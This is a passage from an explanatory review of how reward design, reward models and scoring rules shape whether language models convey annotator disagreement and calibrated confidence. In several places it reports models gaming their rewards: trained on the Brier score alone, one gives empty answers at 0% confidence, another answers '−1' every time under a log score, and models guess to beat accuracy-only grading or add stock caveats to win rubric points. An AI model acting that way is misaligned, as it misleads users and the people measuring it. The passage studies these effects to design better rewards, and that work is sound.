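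In the second phase, GRPO rewarded two things. GPT-4o-mini scored the rationale against the example. On the 60/40 comment, 71% of this score depended on spotting reasons for disagreement, compared with 14% on a unanimous comment. The other part of the reward was

1 − |stated share − annotators' share|.

For the 60/40 comment, "offensive, 60%" scores the full 1.0 and "offensive, 90%" scores 0.7. "Not offensive, 60%" implies that 40% would find the comment offensive, so it scores 0.8. The minority label with modest confidence can therefore score higher than the majority label with too much confidence.

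Lu and colleagues compared DPUA with models that learned only the majority label and models that also learned rationales and confidence. They then trained both kinds of comparison model further with an accuracy reward of +1 for the majority label and −1 for the other label. The table shows the gap between the share each model stated and the annotators' share, averaged over the three tasks.

| Training | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
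|---|---|---|
| Supervised, majority label only | 21.9 points | 24.7 points |
| The same, then accuracy reward | 22.3 | 23.7 |
| Supervised, with rationale and confidence | 16.2 | 15.4 |
| The same, then accuracy reward | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| DPUA | 15.1 | 14.2 |

In the second row, Lu and colleagues report the same offensiveness gap (0.2022) and correlation (0.6077) for both models, which looks like a copying error.

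The accuracy reward hardly changed the gap, whereas the majority reward on ChaosNLI did obvious damage. This is probably because an accuracy reward is the same for "offensive, 60%" as for "offensive, 99%", so it does not directly train the stated number, whereas Wu and colleagues used the stated number itself as the majority reward. An accuracy reward should still make the verdict more uniform across repeated runs, but a gap computed from the stated confidence would not show this.

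Ordinary supervised training with rationales and confidence already produced more than four-fifths of DPUA's improvement over majority labels. The full method was also slightly more accurate than the other methods on all three tasks. Lu and colleagues tested removing one part of DPUA at a time and report that the supervised phase raised the correlation with the annotators by 15% for sarcasm and 19% for offensiveness. Those figures equal the differences between full DPUA and supervised training on majority labels alone, so they may include the effect of both phases.

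Some of the learning carried over to new tasks. Qwen3's gap on sarcasm fell from 42 points without training to 30 after DPUA training on emotions alone, compared with 36 after the supervised alternative. But when models trained on offensiveness judged sarcasm, the supervised alternative had the smaller gap, 24 points against 26. Two people also rated how well Qwen3's rationales reflected ambiguity or possible disagreement, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.85 before training to 3.64 after the supervised phase and 3.99 after both phases.

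### With only one vote per question

Lu and colleagues' reward works because they know what share of annotators voted each way. Suppose a developer has only one random annotator's vote for each comment, recorded as 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive". If the model states a share of q, the reward is q when the vote is "offensive" and 1 − q when it isn't. On average, this gives the same straight line as an accuracy reward, so the model gets the highest reward on the 60/40 comment by answering 100%. This happens because the forecast with the lowest average absolute error is the median outcome, and the median of 60 ones and 40 zeros is one. The closeness reward in SHALA-LLM has the same weakness. If it compared each prediction with one random vote, the average distance for the 60/40 comment would be 0.40 for an answer of 100% and 0.54 for an answer of 60%.

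Using a handful of votes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If 90% of the public finds a comment offensive, five random voters will all call it offensive 59% of the time. The median share of "offensive" votes is therefore 100%, so a model that can't predict which five people will vote should still answer 100%.

Proper scoring rules avoid the overconfidence that comes from rewarding the majority answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses supervised training on the average vote when several people have labelled an item, and reinforcement learning with proper scoring rules when only one has. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) tests a related method, PRDO, which rewards the model according to the log score of the distribution it states.

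Collecting more votes does not help if the model still gives one-word verdicts. Even if a developer sets the reward at 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive", the model gets the highest reward by always answering "offensive". GRPO also removes information about how close the vote was, because its normalisation turns rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 into the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. A comment with a 60/40 vote then trains the model towards the majority answer as strongly as a comment with a unanimous vote.

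Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found a more extreme version of this in film recommendations. A film that one of 40 people suggested could receive the same advantage as a film that all 40 suggested, if it was the only hit in its group.

Li and colleagues mainly study the noise that comes from rewarding a model against one person's answer. When someone on Reddit asks for films, several people usually reply, and 88% of the suggested titles appear in only one person's reply. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people for each training example and rewards the model only for naming that person's films. Li and colleagues calculated that 85% of the variation in the advantages came from which person was picked. In 55% of the comparisons, all the sampled lists earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

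A pooled reward instead credited any film that at least one person had suggested, and training used each request equally often, however many people had replied. This method needed only 25% to 53% as many steps to match the scores Rank-GRPO reached after 2,000 steps, though Rank-GRPO caught up in several comparisons with longer training. The results were similar on ProtoQA, a set of everyday questions with about 100 respondents each. After 250 steps, the model trained with the pooled reward found 3.7 percentage points more of the respondents' answers than the model trained on one respondent at a time, but the latter eventually caught up.

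Li and colleagues prove that, when the scale of advantages is fixed, rewarding the model based on one random respondent's answer gives the same average update as averaging the reward over all respondents, but with more noise. Averaging can therefore save time and computing power, but it won't make one-word verdicts preserve a 60/40 split among respondents.

A developer could also reward a whole group of verdicts for matching the public's split, so that about 60 in 100 are "offensive". Standard GRPO is a poor fit for this because it subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, which leaves zero when all the answers share one score. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tested rewards that depend on the other answers in the group. The model was prompted to imagine being a randomly selected adult in a given country and to answer a survey question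 with a single letter. A modified algorithm, Team-GRPO, had a lower error than GRPO at every checkpoint and in every repeat of the experiment.

### Reasoning models and divided annotators

Most people use models that companies have already trained, often with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming. Ni and colleagues examined whether models trained with such rewards, called reasoning models, are worse at predicting how people will disagree. They compared five reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with five ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. They asked the ordinary models to answer directly and, separately, to reason first (chain-of-thought prompting). They ran the tests with and without worked examples and used two ways of reading the model's prediction, for a total of 60 settings.

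The five datasets covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot replies, and three kinds of emotion. The researchers drew 1,000 random items from each dataset, plus a separate set of 200 on which a third to half of the annotators were in the minority. The table shows how often one kind of model beat another in 50 matched comparisons based on stated percentages.

| Measure | Reasoning model beats ordinary model | Chain-of-thought beats direct answers (ordinary models) |
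|---|---|---|
| Gap from annotators' shares, divided items | 18% | 70% |
| Gap from annotators' shares, random items | 62% | 72% |
| Variance correlation, random items | 40% | 64% |
| Predicting the majority label (F1), random items | 36% | 66% |

The 18% in the table is the share of comparisons on divided items (9 of 50) in which the reasoning models beat both direct answers and chain-of-thought answers. This is less bad than it sounds, because if all three approaches were equally good, each would come first only about a third of the time. The reasoning models beat direct answers in 25 of the 50 comparisons and chain-of-thought answers in 11, so they were no worse than ordinary models that answered directly, but clearly worse than ordinary models that reasoned first.

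One would expect the contrast between 18% and 62% if the models simply gave more extreme percentages, which helps on random items, many of which have near-unanimous votes, and hurts on divided ones. But the divided set also favors answers near 50%, whether or not a model can identify which items are contested. A program that answered "50%" to everything would be off by at most 17 points on any item in that set, while the average gaps for the three approaches ranged from 19 to 29 points. Variance correlation is a better test of whether a model can identify the items that divide people, and the reasoning models' win rate of 40% on that measure was not a statistically significant deficit.

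Chain-of-thought helped the ordinary models on every measure, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. But longer reasoning didn't reliably help the reasoning models. When Ni and colleagues replaced the marker that ends these models' reasoning with the word "Wait" to make them continue, only one of eight comparisons showed a significant improvement.

The comparison also can't show that accuracy rewards caused the weakness. Ni and colleagues compared finished models that differ in much of their later training, whereas Wu and colleagues kept the model, data and prompt the same and changed only the reward. Among the reasoning models, only the largest, DeepSeek-R1, went through large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The four smaller ones are Llama and Qwen models that learned by supervised training on R1's written answers. Yet the ordinary model at the smallest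 size, Tülu 3.1, had been through a round of RLVR.

The results for individual models weaken the case further. On divided items, DeepSeek-R1 beat both versions of its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, in 5 of 10 comparisons, although some of the margins were tiny. The four smaller reasoning models did so in only 4 of 40. Most of the deficit therefore comes from these smaller models, which imitated R1, and imitating one written answer per question may reduce variety for reasons unrelated to an accuracy reward.

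To find out how the models reached their predictions, Ni and colleagues read R1's and V3's answers to 40 items on which the two differed sharply. In 85% of cases, R1 focused on the annotation guidelines and reasoned as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 considered how people from different backgrounds might react. One post gloated about "the left" being upset over a Supreme Court retirement. R1 tended to reason that a post without slurs or profanity would get no votes for hate speech, whereas V3 reasoned that people on the left might find such posts offensive. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code, where answers are objective, taught R1 to focus on the objective parts of a prompt. That is plausible, but they chose the items because the two models disagreed, so the 85% is weak evidence about ordinary cases.

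The ordinary models' wider predictions were not always more accurate. These models often gave higher hate-speech scores to posts with capital letters or exclamation marks. For a post that read "DEFEND EUROPA", an ordinary model predicted that 60% of annotators would see hate speech and a reasoning model predicted 30%, but none of the annotators did. Another post insulted Muslims without using any standard swear words, and 75% of annotators saw hate speech in it. The reasoning model predicted 70% and the ordinary model 30%.

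Much smaller models trained on real votes often did better than either kind. Ni and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a text classifier, on the share of annotators who chose each label, using up to 2,000 items per task. On hate speech, its variance correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best large model using stated percentages. On negative emotions, the figures were 0.53 and 0.44. DeBERTa failed on preferences between chatbot replies, where its correlation was 0.02 and the best large model's was 0.23.

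## Do reward models and graders penalise hedged answers?

Annotators' votes work as a reward when the answer is one of a few labels, but most chatbot replies are free text, and nobody has polled the public on them. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Training will make hedged replies more common only if the reward model, or another grader, scores them above blunt ones.

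### How a split vote becomes a winner

The usual reward model reads a prompt and a reply and gives one number. Training links these numbers to people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set out before extending it:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that someone prefers A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise log loss on the recorded choices.

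Suppose reply A flatly calls the comment offensive, reply B explains that readers would be divided, and 60 of 100 people prefer A. If the developer trains the reward model on each vote separately, the best prediction is a 60% chance that a person prefers A, which requires A's score to exceed B's by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the developer records only that A won, the loss keeps falling however large that gap grows. If a new group of five people picks the winner by majority vote each time, the best gap is 0.77, and with groups of a hundred it is nearly 4.

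Even with the correct reward gap, reinforcement learning can nearly eliminate reply B. With the usual KL penalty, it multiplies the model's starting odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). At a β of 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies those odds by 58, so a model that starts with even odds ends up giving A 98% of the time. It would reproduce the 60/40 split only at a β of 1.

A single score per reply also hides why a vote was close. Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two replies' scores. A gap near zero could therefore mean that nobody sees much difference between the replies, or that half the public strongly prefers each.

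### Divided preferences in real data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on two collections of paired replies, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with individual annotators' judgements for each. Annotators diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, most often because of length. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot listed factors to consider in 356 words, while another said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference.

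Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry model on majority winners and another on the individual votes. On MultiPref pairs with a clear, agreed preference, the first gave its favoured reply an average probability of 79%, and the second gave 67%. The second model did not learn which pairs divide people, although mathematically it should have. Divided pairs had a smaller gap between the two replies' scores than agreed pairs in 46% of comparisons for the model trained on majorities and 44% for the one trained on votes, where guessing would give 50%. For two larger public reward models, the figures were 49% and 40%.

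Training on individual votes thus made the model less certain about everything, much as label smoothing did in Kohli's experiments. The algebra applies to pairs with many votes, whereas MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and the model has to recognise divisive pairs it has never seen. A different kind of reward model that predicts ratings from 1 to 5 did slightly better. When trained on combined ratings, its average gap was 1.57 points on agreed preferences, 1.22 on divided ones and 0.86 on ties. Disagreement thus narrowed the gap somewhat, but it remained far too large for the model to treat divided pairs as ties.

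Developers also use language models as judges, by prompting them to compare replies. Zhang and colleagues counted how often such a judge named a winner:

| Annotators' view of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge noticed ties to some extent, but it picked a winner in strongly divided pairs at least as often as in agreed ones.

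Judges may mark down a hedged reply that holds back an answer but still favour one that lists several. On requests with several possible meanings, replies that covered more than one meaning scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, while replies that asked the user to clarify scored 6.94. Zhang and colleagues also found six ambiguous requests in WildBench, a test based on real user requests, where one model had asked for clarification. The model lost on five of them. Six cases are very few, but the result is consistent with these scores.

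### Blunt wording and hedged wording

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether hedging itself lowers an answer's score on questions with known answers. It keeps the answer the same and changes only how confident the wording is. The paper argues that a competent reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All the reward models it tested significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained a hedge.

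*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had already found that reward models for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, gave higher scores to replies with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. Human habits may contribute to this bias, since people in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) relied on only 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", against 84% for "I am sure it's". But people can sensibly rely less on a doubtful answer without rating it badly.

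A slight preference among raters for blunt replies is enough to make hedged ones much less likely. If 55% of raters prefer the blunt version of a reply to the hedged version, an accurate Bradley–Terry reward model scores the blunt version 0.20 higher. If the two versions start out equally likely, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1 shifts the odds to 7.4 to 1 in favour of the blunt version, so the hedged version's probability falls from 50% to 12%.

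Developers can reduce the bias. One method in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* adds confidence scores to the reward model's training examples so that the model learns to connect confidence with quality. A second method in the paper adjusts each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error while keeping performance comparable to ordinary PPO. *One Bias After Another* instead looks for a direction in the reward model's internal activity that tracks hedging and uses it to correct the score. This significantly reduced the bias in every model tested.

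The ideal ranking puts a confident correct answer above a hedged one, which is reasonable for a question like the capital of Italy. For the 60/40 comment, it puts "offensive" above "probably offensive" if "offensive" is the correct answer, even though "most readers would find this offensive, but many wouldn't" is more accurate than either. A reward model corrected with factual questions may still not score that reply highest.

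### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Tests with an answer key create a similar pressure without any reward model. On an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and a blank earns zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep inventing facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

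The argument applies to how developers choose models as well as how they train them. If two models know the same facts but only one admits doubt, the one that always guesses gets the higher score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that adding a few tests for invented facts won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

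Their proposal is to put a confidence threshold, t, in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

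Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that mainstream tests should adopt such penalties and state them in the question. When the penalty is unstated, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. Stating it lets one model do well at every penalty level by changing how often it answers.

The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), describes the same incentive as a reward for abstaining, which earns t, while a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. It also tests the proposal on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy grading, abstaining this way lowered every model's score, including GPT-5's, which fell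 from 0.49 to 0.42. With an announced penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, it raised every score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

Finished models that have been trained to reason can abstain far less often than ordinary ones. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning to reason left only 63. A version that learned to reason by supervised training left 76, so an accuracy reward isn't necessary for the effect. Answering more questions doesn't always mean worse calibration. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered against 480 for DeepSeek-V3, yet its expected calibration error was lower on the questions both attempted (0.32 against 0.50).

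### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The four models in the later version abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller models may not use the threshold at all. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

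In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, and their decisions still barely changed with the threshold, so not knowing their chances of being right can't fully explain the behavior. Larger models seem to respond more to the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B abstained more as the stated threshold rose and as its own confidence fell.

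Developers can also train models directly to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 50% for a λ of 1 and 99% for a λ of 100, the value suggested for medical diagnosis. With a λ of 0, a wrong answer earns the same reward as "I don't know", and the method becomes ordinary RLVR.

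Small changes to the prompt can greatly alter how often a model trained to abstain does so. Moon trained a seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, which it hadn't seen in training, the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 93%. The same method worked better on a Qwen model, so the OLMo result doesn't prove that models can't learn the skill.

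### Disputed is not the same as unknown

Under all of these schemes, an answer's expected score depends on how likely it is to match the key. That likelihood is a good measure of what the model knows when the question is about a birthday, but on a contested question it depends on how the developer sets the key. The table gives the expected score for labelling the 60/40 comment "offensive", given that "I don't know" always scores zero.

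| Who sets the key | Accuracy only | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Majority of five | 0.68 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| Majority of a hundred | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Always "offensive" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 75% and a key from one annotator, the best reply is "I don't know", which is misleading because a model can know exactly how people divide on the comment. If a hundred annotators vote on the key, the best reply is an unqualified "offensive". The public is split the same way in both cases, but the scheme has no option for a reply that describes the split.

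Kalai and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They call their three categories (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") incomplete, and note that a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. They also set aside questions whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt, such as whether a question about "phones" means mobile phones or landlines. In the later version, they add that real users rarely state a threshold, and say they would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". But even a well-calibrated "I would guess offensive" only describes the model's doubt and leaves out that people judge the question differently.

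### Scoring with a distribution

A reward model can represent disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each reply. The simplest version predicts a mean and a spread, assuming that people's opinions of the reply follow a bell curve. When Zhang and colleagues trained such a model, it identified pairs of replies that people disagreed about better than chance, with 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. It also predicted preferences as accurately as a Bradley–Terry model. Another version, which predicted how many people would give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These results clearly improve on 44% to 49%, but such a model would still misjudge many pairs.

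Fang and colleagues prove that choices between pairs can't reveal the size of the spread. The predicted probability that people prefer A depends on the difference between the means divided by the combined spread, so doubling every mean and every spread leaves this probability unchanged. They solve this by also asking whether each reply clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one.

Suppose the bars are at 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of people find a reply acceptable and 50% find it good, its bell curve must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 69% find another reply acceptable and 50% find it good, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2. These two percentages are enough to show that the second reply is more divisive.

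The method improved both the reward models and the chatbots trained with them on four datasets with divided preferences. But the answers to the two extra questions came from other reward models or AI judges, so the learned spread may partly reflect those models' tendencies rather than differences between people.

A bell curve also has only one peak. If half of the raters give a reply 0 out of 4 and half give it 4, the curve peaks at 2, which nobody chose. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a score. Each run gives a different score, and the scores from many runs can form several peaks.

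They compared these scores with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. The model's score distributions had separate clusters for 38% of replies whose human helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of replies that some people rated low and others high. The spread in the model's scores therefore tracks human disagreement only partly.

A tougher test compares the model with a single fixed distribution that ignores the reply and reflects how people rate in general. For helpfulness, the diffusion model was closer to the human ratings on all three distance measures that Wang and colleagues used. For correctness, it was closer on one, and the fixed distribution was closer on the other two. The human distributions are themselves rough because each reply has only a few ratings.

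The spread of scores affects a model only if training uses it. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores into one number when they trained a chatbot, which discarded the information about disagreement. For choosing among finished replies, they also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, which improved results by less than 0.4 points. This rule could matter more on contested questions. If half of people rate a blunt verdict 0 and half rate it 4, its mean and standard deviation are both 2, so it scores 1.2. A hedged reply that everyone rates 2 still scores 2. The rule would therefore favour the hedged reply, but it would equally favour an uninformative reply that everyone rates 2.

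### Credit for acknowledging disagreement

A developer could instead write the desired behaviour into a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge applies to each reply. Rubrics are already used to train leading models. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 learned from a rubric-guided judge, and Kimi K3 from one that writes its own rubric and compares replies in a tournament. Neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

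Agnihotri and Kapoor built a judge that gives a calibrated probability that an answer is correct. Using that probability as the reward for training a small Qwen model raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly as much as using the answer key did. But mathematics questions have one right answer. On a contested question, a model giving one-word verdicts would still get the most reward by always choosing the majority answer, so a calibrated judge doesn't teach it to express doubt.

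A rubric that gives a point for mentioning disagreement would reward the behaviour directly, but it would also encourage stock caveats. A model would earn the point most reliably by adding "opinions differ" to every reply, even when all 100 readers had called a comment offensive. Judges do seem to favour some standard additions to a reply. When Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of refusals that had divided annotators, in 77% of cases the judge chose the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help.

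*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalises excessive hedging. Its judge rewards captions for the accuracy of their claims, so a model could avoid mistakes by being vague. To prevent this, the method limits the number of uncertain phrases based on the caption's length and cuts the reward by about 10% for each one over the limit. Five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. This discourages unnecessary hedging, but the method also counts hedges about details that are unclear in the image.

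A better rubric would score a caveat according to whether people disagree about the item. Suppose a caveat earns 1 point on a contested item and loses c points on a settled one. If a model assigns probability d to the item being contested, adding the caveat raises its expected score only when d is greater than c/(1 + c). The abstention schemes use the same threshold, but for error instead of disagreement. With a c of 3, the model should add the caveat only when d is above 75%.

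Lu and colleagues' DPUA came close to this, but it relied on labels from several people per item to identify where they disagreed. Without those labels, a developer would have to rely on a reward model or judge to recognise contested questions, and most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested did no better than chance at that.

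## Can a model be rewarded for stating honest probabilities?

Graders often fail to recognise a good hedge, so a developer can instead ask the model for a probability, such as "offensive, 60%", and score it with a formula. Proper scoring rules are suitable formulas because they favour the true probability and can work from one outcome per question. One outcome is usually all that is available, because few datasets contain enough votes to show what share of people agree.

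### Why the Brier score favours honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q. The average score is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The model's stated probability, q, affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, stating 70% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.40. The added penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. Without the squaring, the model would again do best by claiming 100%.

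A developer can't use the Brier score as the only reward, though. A model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that had already learned to answer questions and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero.

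### Paying for the right answer as well

In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, discusses what might be wrong with its answer, and states a confidence. It receives the ordinary accuracy reward, 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0.

Take an answer with a 60% chance of being right. If the model honestly states 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, an average of 0.36. If it claims 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.20. In general, the average reward is

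p² − (q − p)².

A model that states its probability honestly therefore earns p² on average, where p is the chance that its answer is right. Because p² rises with p, the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. With honest probabilities, an answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn only 0.16, and a deliberately wrong one would earn nothing.

The log score, which is the log loss of supervised fine-tuning used as a penalty, doesn't combine as well with the accuracy reward. An answer with an honest 60% confidence receives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 (with natural logarithms), while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence receives exactly zero. The model therefore gets more reward for a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

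This happens because the log score's penalty has no upper limit. A model that states 0.1% confidence in an answer that turns out to be right receives a penalty of 6.9, far more than the 1 point it gains for being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule is safe to combine with an accuracy reward only if, at every confidence level, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the accuracy reward. With the Brier score, that difference is at most 1, so a reward of 1 is enough. With the log score, no finite reward is enough, although a larger one limits the problem to answers with a very small chance of being right.

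To test this, the researchers invented a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. When trained with the log score, the model soon answered "−1" nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. Training with the log score doesn't always have this effect. On HotpotQA, a set of real questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, accuracy was 59.5% with the log score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

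### How well RLCR works

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on either HotpotQA or mathematics. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions. They then tested each model on similar questions and on several datasets of other kinds.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
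|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Accuracy | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The model trained on accuracy came close to giving 100% confidence every time. Its error was 0.37, which is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by always giving 100%. RLCR removed nearly all of this error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The reward seems to matter more than the instruction to discuss possible mistakes. Adding that instruction to the accuracy-trained model reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without it.

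The results on other datasets are weaker. RLCR roughly halved the error compared with the accuracy reward, but the remaining gap of 21 to 25 points between confidence and accuracy is still large. A developer could instead keep the accuracy-trained model and train a second model to predict its mistakes. The best such predictors had errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA, 0.10 on mathematics, and 0.24 and 0.27 on the other datasets, so RLCR's advantage over them is modest, though it requires running only one model.

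A low calibration error also doesn't mean that a model's stated confidence reliably distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. RLCR improved calibration more for some models than for others. For an OLMo 2 model, the error was 0.38 with the accuracy reward and 0.09 with RLCR, while for Qwen3-8B it was 0.36 and 0.23.

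### What the number means on a contested question

RLCR rewards a model for accurately stating the chance that its answer matches the key. For the 60/40 comment, "offensive" is always the best verdict, but the best confidence to state with it depends on who sets the key.

| Who sets the key | Best stated confidence | Average reward for stating it | Average reward for stating 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
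| One random annotator | 60% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Majority of five | 68% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Majority of a hundred | 98% | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Always "offensive" | 100% | 1.00 | 0.84 |

When the answer key always gives the majority's answer, a model that states the public's actual split loses 0.16 points each time. So it learns to say "offensive, 100%", which accurately predicts the key but misrepresents what the public thinks.

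If the answer key is drawn afresh from the annotators' answers each time, the model's stated probability tends towards 60%. An accuracy reward leads to certainty even with these random keys, so the scoring rule matters here. As in supervised training, drawing keys at random fails if the model can memorise individual votes.

A model trained this way would still answer "offensive" in every run, and readers could see that people disagree only from the probability attached to it. With three or more labels, the model would also leave out how the remaining probability is divided among the others, unless the developer asks for a probability for every label.

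Subtracting the stated probability from the reward can also keep a model's answers split. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that chooses among listed options and earns 1 if its choice matches the key and 0 if not, minus the probability it gave that choice. Suppose 60% of annotators choose "offensive", the model gives it 90%, and the key comes from one random annotator. "Offensive" then earns 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 on average, and "not offensive" earns 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Training therefore moves probability to "not offensive" until the split is 60/40, where both options earn zero. On average, the updates follow the slope of the Brier score. If the key is the majority label instead, training stops only when "offensive" reaches 100%.

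Training a model to state honest probabilities may not require reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* points out that when the options are fixed and the labels known, a developer can use the scoring rule directly as the training loss, which has the same optimum as reinforcement learning and less noise. In *SanSi*'s comparison, reinforcement learning had slightly lower calibration errors than supervised training in all three repeats (0.064 to 0.093, against 0.079 to 0.100), with similar accuracy. With either method, the model has to give a probability to each option without reasoning in writing first.

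### Which of these predictions have been tested?

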